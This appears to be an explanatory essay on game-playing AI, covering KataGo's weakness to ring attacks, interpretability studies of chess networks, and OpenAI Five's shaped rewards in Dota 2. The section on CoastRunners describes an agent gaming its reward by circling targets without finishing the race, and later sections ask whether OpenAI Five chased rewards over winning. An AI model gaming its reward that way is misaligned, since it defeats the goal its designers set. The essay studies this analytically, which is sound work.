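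*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing transformer and convolutional layers cut the success rate of ring attacks from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the vision transformer's losses show that convolution is not the root of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Two copies of the same program share the same blind spot, so neither exploits the other's mistake, and the results of their games don't reveal it.

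### A wrong estimate or a wrong goal

These defeats could be failures of competence, in which KataGo plays to win but misjudges rings. Alternatively, training could have taught the network to seek patterns that usually accompany winning, even when they lead to defeat.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues lends some support to the second reading. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by moving or recoloring one or two stones. This did not change the best moves or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few groups of units in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the change, and training against ring attacks altered the same units. The estimate of who would win was therefore strongly affected by a feature of the board that had almost no bearing on the result.

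However, in the lost games KataGo chose moves that, by its own estimate, made victory almost certain. The estimate was wrong, but that doesn't mean KataGo had a goal other than winning, such as keeping a ring. Further training on ring positions corrected the estimates for the shapes it covered, with no change to the reward. AlphaGo's habit of giving up territory is also evidence that these programs don't value the usual signs of success for their own sake.

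A failure of competence is therefore the better explanation for the full program. The evidence is less decisive for the network alone, because a network that overrates rings and one that favors rings for their own sake would mostly play the same moves. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases like those they have found in chess, where the network correctly estimates which of two moves is more likely to win but still prefers the other.

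### What the networks represent

AlphaZero's network has two output parts, a policy head that produces move probabilities and a value head that produces a value estimate. Both use the same internal layers, which researchers can examine for information about the game.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network using probes, simple models that predict a concept from the activity of one layer. It found a broad range of them, although the network had never trained on human games. Probing each layer at successive stages of training showed when and where a concept appeared. For example, the advantage of having both bishops was clearest late in training, in the middle and later layers.

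Such a concept need not be a goal or come from training to win. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment on Chess-GPT, a language model trained only on written lists of moves. Chess-GPT too represents the board internally and uses that representation in its computations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) divides a chess network's activity into many small features, interprets each from the squares where it is most active, and checks the interpretation against explicit rules about the position.

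*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for extracting concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another program, then showed example positions to four leading grandmasters, who afterwards solved more positions of the same kind than before. The concepts therefore seem to capture something useful about chess, not just quirks of one network. According to the paper, AlphaZero and human players also differ in their aims. AlphaZero trains to evaluate positions accurately assuming best play, whereas a human may choose a move because a particular opponent is likely to answer it badly.

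A network could play well by recognizing patterns or by working out what will happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for look-ahead in Leela's network, which they ran without the search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position where the solution worked less well. They then copied the network's activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered position into the original.

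Replacing a square's activity made the correct move less likely if that square held important information. Besides the altered square and the first move's destination, the square with the largest effect was the destination of the player's following move, two turns ahead. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the remaining squares, the equivalent cut was from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also read this future move from the network with 92% accuracy.

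Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that Leela had solved, so they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. Other researchers have found planning inside an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban.

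The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activity of Leela's intermediate layers through its policy head to see which move the network would have chosen at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output replaced it with another. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The lost solutions were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with quiet moves.

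In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head preferred. Look-ahead also worked normally. Adjusting the network's activity to counteract its growing preference for safe play in the late layers recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

So the policy head can favor safe moves over winning ones, even when the same network's value head ranks the moves correctly. The reward did not favor safety over winning. Sandmann and colleagues calculate that the policy's training target would put almost all its weight on the winning move in these positions. The network probably learned to favor quiet moves too broadly because they are so often right in ordinary games.

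### Where the win objective sits

The code that applies the rules defines winning exactly, and nothing the network learns can change that definition. But early in a game the search almost never reaches a finished position, so it relies on the value head's estimate of the outcome. That estimate can be badly wrong, as KataGo's was about rings of stones.

The policy head learns from the search's visit counts, so its training is one step further from the game's result. Without the search, it is best described as predicting which moves a search would favor, with some biases of its own.

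That is enough for strong play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as a weak professional, with a rating near 2,740 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. They estimate its rating at about 4,500 when it searches with 512 visits per move. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's policy network reached a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues also tested it there, with some randomness added to the opening moves, and it reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the time limit.

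Yet 45.6% of the puzzles with lost solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those mates take the player only two moves. A short search can reach such a mate, which the rules score as +1 even if the policy head gives a quiet move a much higher probability.

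## OpenAI Five: training with rewards for gold, kills and towers

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each team defends a base in one corner of a square map and wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Every player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes, with defensive towers along them, connect the bases. Each team also has a steady supply of creeps, computer-controlled soldiers that march down the lanes and attack whatever they meet. Heroes who kill creeps, enemy heroes and buildings gain experience, which improves their abilities, and gold, which buys items. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units.

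OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let one player control several units. At each step it received about 16,000 values describing what a human player could see, and each hero had 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from. AlphaZero's search gave every position its own training target. OpenAI Five did not search ahead, so its network had to learn from rewards, and its developers added many of them to make it easier to determine which actions had led to success or failure.

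### How the network learned

Five copies of a single network with about 159 million parameters each controlled one hero. Most of the parameters belonged to an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, which helps when much of the map is hidden. The copies could not send each other messages. Irpan, a researcher who blogged about the 2018 announcement, pointed out that they hardly needed to, because each copy had access to its teammates' positions, health and spells, and could infer their recent actions from changes in that information.

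OpenAI trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but only a little at a time. Let w be an action's new probability divided by the probability it had when the agent took it, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO adjusts the network to increase

min( w·A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip limits w to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out better than average, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that. This keeps one lucky episode from changing the policy too much.

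The advantage estimate combines the errors in the value function's predictions over the following steps:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,  where δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so an error 20 steps later (just under three seconds of play) counted about a third as much as an immediate one. The machines that played the games also sent them for training in pieces of about 34 seconds. A win ten minutes away could therefore affect a decision only through the value function V, once V had learned which positions tend to lead to wins. A reward for damaging a tower could directly affect the decision to attack it.

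The agent played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Without the past versions, it might have forgotten how to beat strategies that its latest opponent no longer used. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N·pᵢ)

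Here N is the number of past versions and pᵢ is the probability of choosing version i. The score did not change when the past version won, so the agent kept facing opponents that could still beat it.

Training began on June 30, 2018, from random weights and without replays of human games. By the match against the world champions in April 2019, training had used about 770 PFlop/s-days of computation. One PFlop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. This total covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was for playing the games.

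During those ten months the developers kept adding observations and actions, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. More than twenty times, the team carried the trained weights over into a new version, a procedure they called surgery. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. The training took two months and 150 PFlop/s-days, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original.

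### The rewards

Members of the team chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only minor changes. All five heroes receive a team reward, while a solo reward goes to one hero. Berner and colleagues list these weights:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Team |
| Change in an ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
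| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying the last enemy barracks (extra reward) | 4 | Team |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Obtaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items to heroes | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
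| Striking the final blow on an enemy creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing an allied creep before the enemy can | 0.15 | Solo |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| Spending a unit of gold without using the courier | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Change in health, from none to full | 2 | Solo |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells, from none to full | 0.75 | Solo |
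| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo |

Kills have negative weights because they also bring gold and experience. With those included, killing a creep earns about 0.4. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, which is multiplied by a weight of 2. Falling from full to half health therefore lowers the reward by 0.56, and falling from half health to none lowers it by 1.44. For towers, shrines and barracks, the agent earns two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building takes damage and the rest when it is destroyed.

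The agent could learn despite some mistakes in this reward scheme. OpenAI found several bugs in the training of the version that beat amateur teams in 2018, including one that penalized heroes heavily for reaching level 25.

### Following one tower through the formulas

Suppose a team destroys a tier 1 tower 20 minutes into a match, and the hero who lands the last hit gains 200 gold. Assuming for simplicity that the whole tower reward arrives at once, that hero receives a reward of 2.25 + 200 × 0.006 = 3.45, and each teammate receives 2.25.

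The first adjustment mixes each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ the team spirit. When τ is 0, each hero learns only from its own rewards, and when it is 1, all five heroes share their rewards equally. The second adjustment subtracts the opposing team's average reward, so the two teams' rewards sum to zero. The third multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the game time in minutes. At 20 minutes the factor is 0.36.

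| Stage | Hero who struck the last blow | Each teammate | Each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the table | 3.45 | 2.25 | 0 |
| After mixing, with τ = 0.3 | 3.16 | 2.32 | 0 |
| After subtracting the other team's average | 3.16 | 2.32 | −2.49 |
| After scaling for time | 1.14 | 0.84 | −0.90 |

The opponents thus learn that losing the tower was bad, although the table has no entry for defending one.

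OpenAI raised the team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values help at first because a hero's reward then depends more on its own actions than on those of its four unskilled teammates. The developers measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best below a rating of about 125, while 0.5 worked best at 150 and 175.

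Rerun had trouble with one item, Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies and can then be picked up by either team. The agents got worse as they began to use it, and they kept improving only when the developers banned it. The researchers suspect that rewards became too erratic for the value function to predict when such a valuable item changed hands. The original run may have avoided the problem because it added the item after raising team spirit to 1.

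All rewards except the one for winning shrink over the course of a match, because heroes grow stronger and can kill far more late in the game. Without this scaling, most of the reward would come from the late game and training would neglect the opening. The scaling also makes the reward for winning larger relative to the others as the match goes on.

Even so, the other rewards can add up to nearly as much as the reward for winning. Suppose each hero on one team gains 440 gold a minute for 45 minutes, and each opponent gains 400. After the subtraction and time scaling, this 10% lead earns each hero on the richer team a reward of about 4.2, compared with 5 for winning.

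### Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) use a bicycle example to show how extra rewards can go wrong. The rider loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this problem in 1998. Their simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point because they had rewarded it for heading towards the goal but had not penalized it for heading away.

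Taking away 3 for every step back solves the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with these added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

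[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions cannot change. If Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the extra rewards change it to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

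Ng and colleagues also proved that any other way of adding rewards, apart from rescaling the original reward, can lead to a worse policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain agents learn in exactly the same way if they start with Φ built into their estimates of Q instead of receiving these extra rewards. Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about which states are good, which is close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of how to play in the initial value function.

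### Which of the Dota rewards fit the theorem

Berner and colleagues based their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee does not apply. None of the reward terms fits the potential-based form exactly, though some come much closer than others.

The rewards for health and mana come closest to potential-based shaping. Each is the change in a quantity Φ that depends on the current state, so a hero that loses half its health loses reward and gets it back by healing. But OpenAI Five uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of the exact formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If a hero gains 1 point of reward for healing and loses it again five minutes later, then at γ = 0.9997 the loss counts for only half as much as the gain, leaving a net discounted reward of 0.5. The exact formula would prevent this by subtracting a little reward at every step on which the hero keeps the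 health. Scaling rewards by game time also keeps gains and losses from canceling, because a gain at 10 minutes is multiplied by 0.6 and a loss at 20 minutes by 0.36.

The rewards for buildings also follow changes in the state, but they break the rule that the final state must have a potential of 0. To satisfy that rule, the agent would have to give back all its tower rewards when the match ended. OpenAI Five kept them, so losing after destroying six towers earned more reward than losing after destroying none, and a policy could increase its total reward by accepting a slightly lower chance of winning in return for more towers.

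A hero's current gold cannot serve as a potential, because the hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing that gold. The total gold a hero has gained would have the right form, but the hero would have to give back the reward at the end of the game. The same holds for experience, kills and deaths. The lane penalty depends on where a hero is rather than on a change, so it doesn't have the right form.

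The theorem also assumes one agent in a fixed environment. OpenAI Five's teammates and opponents changed as it learned, so even perfectly constructed potentials would not have guaranteed the same result from training.

### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what can happen when rewards for intermediate events completely replace the objective. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

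The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the boat as a case of shaping that was not potential-based. This fairly describes the targets, although OpenAI had not added them and was using the game's own score. Making the rewards for the targets potential-based would not have fixed the problem by itself, because the agent earned nothing for finishing the race.

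Dota 2 also has reappearing targets, since new creeps arrive throughout the match and each one is worth gold. But OpenAI Five was also rewarded for winning, and it played against an opponent. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward, to stop the two sides from finding situations that rewarded them both. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, the subtraction leaves every hero with no net reward from that gold. A team that only collects gold also risks losing its base, which would end the match and its chance to collect more.

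### What a distant win is worth

Discounting determines how much winning matters at each point in a match. The table compares the two discount factors from the 2018 run with the highest one OpenAI Five used. The last column shows how much gold, gained at the start of a match, would be worth as much as the 5 points for winning at the end.

| Discount factor γ | Where OpenAI used it | Half-life | Weight after 20,000 steps | Equivalent gold |
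|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | Early in a 2018 run | 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Practically none |
| 0.9997 | Later in the same run | 5 minutes | 0.0025 | 2 units |
| 0.99984 | Highest setting for OpenAI Five | 10 minutes | 0.04 | 35 units |

The direct value of winning is tiny at the start of a match and grows as the end approaches. With ten minutes left and γ = 0.9997, a win is worth about 1.3. Destroying a barracks in the 35th minute gives an immediate reward of about 1.0, because the time scaling has reduced it from 6.

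The researchers tested longer horizons on an agent that was already trained, because they expected only skilled players to plan far ahead, and found that longer horizons raised its win rate. Rerun later matched OpenAI Five with a horizon of 6 minutes, although the original had gone up to 14, so the last extension was probably unnecessary. Irpan wrote that he was most surprised that plain PPO was enough, because he had expected such long games to require something more.

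### Scripts, randomization and exploration

Besides the rewards, the developers supplied knowledge of Dota 2 through hand-written scripts. These decided which items a hero bought and in what order, which of them it kept ready for use, which abilities it improved, and what the courier did. Other rules removed many unavailable actions from the network's choices. The developers thought the agent could eventually play better without the scripts, but it was already beating the best human players with them.

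Giving the network control of actions that a script had handled was risky. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. At first the network used it less well than the script had, and the agent began to change its whole strategy to suit games in which everyone misused it. The developers therefore gave the network control of buyback in only a few games and slowly increased the share. In other cases the agent quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never discovered when it would help.

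During training, the system randomly varied the scripted purchases, partly by inserting items that people often buy for the same hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only use of data from human games.

Random changes to the game during training made the agent try more strategies. OpenAI's first agent, which played one-on-one Dota 2 in 2017, beat scripted bots but played poorly against people. It began to beat people after the developers randomized properties such as health, speed and starting level. When a test player later found a way to beat it consistently, they increased the randomization and he started to lose.

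Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis, posed an exploration problem. Early in training the heroes could not defeat it, so they learned to avoid it, and they kept avoiding it even after they became strong enough to win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in each training game so that even weak heroes could sometimes kill it and discover the reward.

The five heroes also tended to move down one lane as a group and fight whoever they met, which earned rewards quickly but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To prevent this, the developers assigned each hero to certain lanes at the start of a training game and penalized it for leaving them. A later run without these assignments did almost as well, so they may not have been necessary.

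OpenAI also added an entropy bonus, c·S, to the training objective, where S is the entropy of the action probabilities and c is a coefficient. The bonus favors policies that spread their probability over more actions. Early in training, c = 0.01 worked best. Higher values made play too random, and setting c to 0 slowed learning but didn't stop it.

### Training on wins and losses alone

In 2018 OpenAI tested whether the one-on-one agent needed its extra rewards. The best version, which earned rewards for events such as kills and final blows on creeps, had a TrueSkill rating of 90. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through, but still reached 70, the level of a semi-professional.

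Another result also suggests that the agent could learn without some of the rewards. OpenAI had given the one-on-one agent a special reward for creep blocking, in which a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them down. One team member left a two-on-two model training while he was on vacation, and came back to find that it had learned creep blocking without that reward.

Berner and colleagues nevertheless write that the extra rewards were "important for successful training". The two findings are compatible, since making training ten times faster may well decide whether a project succeeds. But neither finding shows whether the five-player game needs the extra rewards. A one-on-one agent doesn't share credit for a win with teammates, and "important" could mean that training fails without the extra rewards or only that it takes too long.

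A small experiment in the 2019 paper provides more direct evidence. It appears to have used the five-player game, since the researchers describe the agent as coordinating fights. They removed all the intermediate rewards and raised γ to 0.99996, which gives a win 20,000 steps away a weight of about 0.45. The agent needed much more training than one with the usual rewards, but it reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, a hand-written bot that could beat beginners had about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had 254. (The one-on-one ratings of 70 and 90 belong to a different scale.)

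The agent trained only on match results played worse at the start of matches than near the end. Bootstrapping would produce this pattern because it improves the value estimates for the end of a match first.

Rewards for winning and losing can therefore teach an agent to play five-player Dota 2 fairly well, given self-play and OpenAI's other aids. OpenAI did not report a full-scale run with only these rewards, so it is unknown whether they could produce a champion. If the tenfold slowdown in the one-on-one game also applied here, matching Rerun would take about 1,500 PFlop/s-days, roughly twice what OpenAI Five used. It could take much more compute if the slowdown grows with the length of the match and the number of heroes.

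## Whether OpenAI Five played to win or to collect its rewards

OpenAI Five was rewarded for many things besides winning, so the finished agent may have been playing either to win or to get gold, kills and towers. Both goals usually call for the same actions.

### Where the two goals part

The reward scheme ties collecting rewards closely to winning. A team cannot reach the enemy's ancient without destroying towers, so the tower rewards mostly lead towards victory. Because the system subtracts the opponents' average reward, a hero gains as much from costing each enemy 100 gold as from earning each teammate 100. The subtraction also makes a defeat worth −5, so a win is worth 10 more than a loss before discounting.

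Still, a perfect reward collector would sometimes accept a lower chance of winning to collect another reward. Suppose a match has lasted 20 minutes and will last ten more. At OpenAI Five's highest discount factor, 0.99984, the difference between winning and losing is worth about 4.9 in reward. Destroying a tier 1 tower is worth about 0.8 after the scaling for game time. A reward collector would take the tower even if that cut its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. But destroying a tower nearly always improves the chance of winning, so this choice seldom arises.

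In a more realistic case, a team is far ahead and could destroy the ancient at minute 20. Waiting one more minute would reduce each hero's reward for winning and damaging the ancient by about 0.56, because of discounting and time scaling. If each hero gains over 270 gold a minute more than its opponents, the reward for the extra gold exceeds this loss. An agent trying to collect the most reward would therefore postpone the win and keep farming (steadily collecting gold) as long as its lead was safe, while an agent playing to win would finish the match.

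The two goals also call for different play when a team is almost certain to lose. A team playing to win should take any risk that might turn the match around, while one playing to collect rewards would take whatever gold and towers it could still get.

### Giving up gold for position

In June 2018, OpenAI described how an early version of OpenAI Five played against amateur and semi-professional teams. The agent repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, the one its heroes could most easily defend, to control the enemy's. Professional teams had adopted this trade only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. The heroes also grouped to take towers before their opponents could organize a response, although grouping takes time away from farming. Blitz rated the agent as about average at landing the final blow on creeps, the basic skill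 of collecting gold.

OpenAI concluded that the agent was optimizing over a long horizon. The behavior rules out an agent that only goes after the nearest gold, but it is consistent with one that maximizes the whole reward scheme. Destroying a tier 1 tower earns every hero on the team a reward of 2.25, the same as 375 gold. A hero farming 440 gold a minute would need 51 seconds to collect that much, so a quick attack on a tower earns more reward than farming. Giving up the safe lane can also increase the agent's reward, since the enemy's lost gold counts in its favor.

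The early version also gave a lot of gold and experience to support heroes, who usually get the lowest priority in human teams. OpenAI said this made the team strong sooner and helped it win quickly. But the rewards could also explain it, because once all five heroes share them equally, a unit of gold earns the same reward whichever hero picks it up. Later versions concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. The gold reward does not directly favor that choice, which suggests the agent had learned something about how gold is useful. However, a strong hero also goes on to earn more gold and destroy more towers, so the agent could also have made that choice to collect more rewards.

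### Large fights and quick spending

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five's style is difficult to analyze rigorously and that the shaped rewards probably influenced it. Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to building up resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but when the enemy avoided fighting, it fell behind, had no way to recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Kills bring gold and experience immediately, so an agent that learned to earn immediate rewards before learning what wins long matches might play this way.

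With further training, the agent began to avoid group fights and gather resources when it was behind, though it still relied on group fights when ahead. Avoiding fights and gathering resources is sensible for a team trying to come back, and it also earns gold.

Even the final version readily used items and powerful abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity. It also spent gold to revive dead heroes early in a match. Player.One reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was not surprised by this, because AI generally favors short-term gains. The reward scheme could encourage such spending, since a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending it, and discounting makes later opportunities worth less. But the same spending kept pressure on the world champions, who lost, so people may simply save too much.

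Some of the aggression came from the match rules. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier that enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly delivered healing items, which led to the agent's high-pressure style because heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

Other habits fit neither goal well. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in April 2019, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, wrote that the agent overvalued one enemy tower when it played from one side of the map. The reward for that tower was the same from either side, so the reward table does not explain the difference. Players also asked why the agent placed four wards, items that reveal part of the map, on the same spot. Another team member guessed that it was making room for more valuable items.

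### Matches against professional teams

The table gives the results Berner and colleagues list for matches against strong teams from August 2018 onwards. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Opponents | Date | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators and former professionals | August 5, 2018 | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
| Team Secret | August 9, 2018 | 17:00 | 38:55, 48:46 |
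| paiN Gaming | August 22, 2018 | None | 52:29 |
| Chinese star players | August 23, 2018 | None | 45:44 |
| Team Lithium | October 5, 2018 | 31:33, 48:16, 48:57 | None |
| SG Esports | January 16, 2019 | 24:29, 25:08, 25:30, 27:36 | None |
| Alliance | February 1, 2019 | 17:11, 28:16, 31:33 | None |
| OG, the world champions | April 13, 2019 | 20:51, 38:18 | None |

All five losses lasted more than 35 minutes, while ten of the 15 wins took less than 30. In seven of those ten, the opponents surrendered. The other three, including a 17-minute win over Alliance and a 21-minute win over OG, show that the agent could finish a match quickly when it was ahead. This is only weak evidence against the idea that it postponed victory to collect more gold, because the agent learned against equally skilled copies of itself, where delay is risky. If waiting lowered the chance of winning by 5 percentage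 points, that alone would reduce its expected reward by about 0.5.

OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent's loss on August 5 came after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Its two defeats later that month at The International, the game's annual world championship, are more informative. According to OpenAI, the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Against paiN Gaming, it then lost to a series of strategic attacks on its territory.

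Packt Hub reported that OpenAI Five had more kills than either team that beat it, but wasted many chances to gather and use resources. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that kills can mislead because gold determines how fast a team grows stronger. Teams also get gold from neutral monsters and buildings, and killing a weak support hero earns less than killing a rich one. The Wire noted that the five heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, although a team needs to cover a large map to keep an advantage.

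In these defeats, the agent was better at getting kills than at winning. But a perfect reward collector would not have played this way either. The scheme rewards gold, not kills as such, so an agent that neglected gold and lost its buildings was doing badly at both collecting rewards and winning. The defeats therefore suggest a lack of skill in long matches more than a preference for rewards over winning.

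OpenAI Five's later improvement supports this reading. OpenAI made only minor changes to the rewards, but OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that beat OG had eight times as much training as the one that played at The International, and won 99.9% of games against that older version. The comparison favors the newer version somewhat, because OpenAI ran it on the newer edition of the game.

OG tried to exploit the agent's known weaknesses. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with unorthodox hero picks and strategies. But OG never put OpenAI Five far behind. The essayist gwern pointed out at the time that the match therefore did not show whether the agent had learned to recover from a deficit or had just become so strong early on that it no longer needed to.

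### How people beat it in public

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a trick that the agent struggled with. The agent won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. A few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without any of the abandoned games, OpenAI Five had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0%.

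The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who took 45 minutes. Only one team managed ten wins in a row, and it did so with a consistent strategy:

- Its players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in separate lanes, a tactic known as split-pushing.
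- They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach their base. Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to destroy when no attacking creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes could not break in.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away.
- Once the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items chosen for damaging buildings. The agent was slow to defend it.

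An agent that only collected rewards would have had strong reason to defend. Losing the ancient lowers the agent's reward by 5 for the defeat, plus a smaller amount for the damage, which is far more than it could gain from any gold within reach at that moment. Split-pushing also took away the agent's towers and the fights that brought it gold. The likelier explanation for its failure to defend, as with KataGo and its rings, is that copies of the same agent rarely attacked each other this way, so self-play gave it little practice in responding.

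The limited choice of heroes may have hidden more of this weakness. Another participant in the Reddit discussion gwern started noted that split-pushing is the usual answer to early group attacks, but that the 17 available heroes did not include those best suited to it. Brockman said nobody in Arena had found the sort of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. He called the agent's scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not fix, but thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

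### Reading the agent's predictions

Two studies looked for plans inside the network. Berner and colleagues point out that an agent that damages a tower may have planned to attack it, or may just be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They attached small networks to the agent's LSTM memory and trained them to predict whether the team would win, how each hero would rank in wealth within its team, and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building.

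Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe the method in more detail. Their added networks also predicted where a hero would go, its future gold, its kills and deaths, and the loss of the team's own buildings. For events such as the fall of a tower, the target at step t is

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. The target is therefore close to 1 just before the event and smaller further ahead of it: 0.78 at 30 seconds, 0.61 at one minute and 0.47 at 90 seconds. A low output can mean that the event is distant or that it is unlikely, so the outputs are not probabilities. For an event beyond the end of a 34-second training piece, the researchers used the added network's own prediction at the end of that piece as the target.

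The researchers chose the cutoff for a positive prediction using 4,000 games of self-play, then tested the predictions on 1,000 others. They plot accuracy over the course of training but give no values in the text. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings were most accurate after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. With later versions, the researchers could also predict attacks further in advance. They conclude that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

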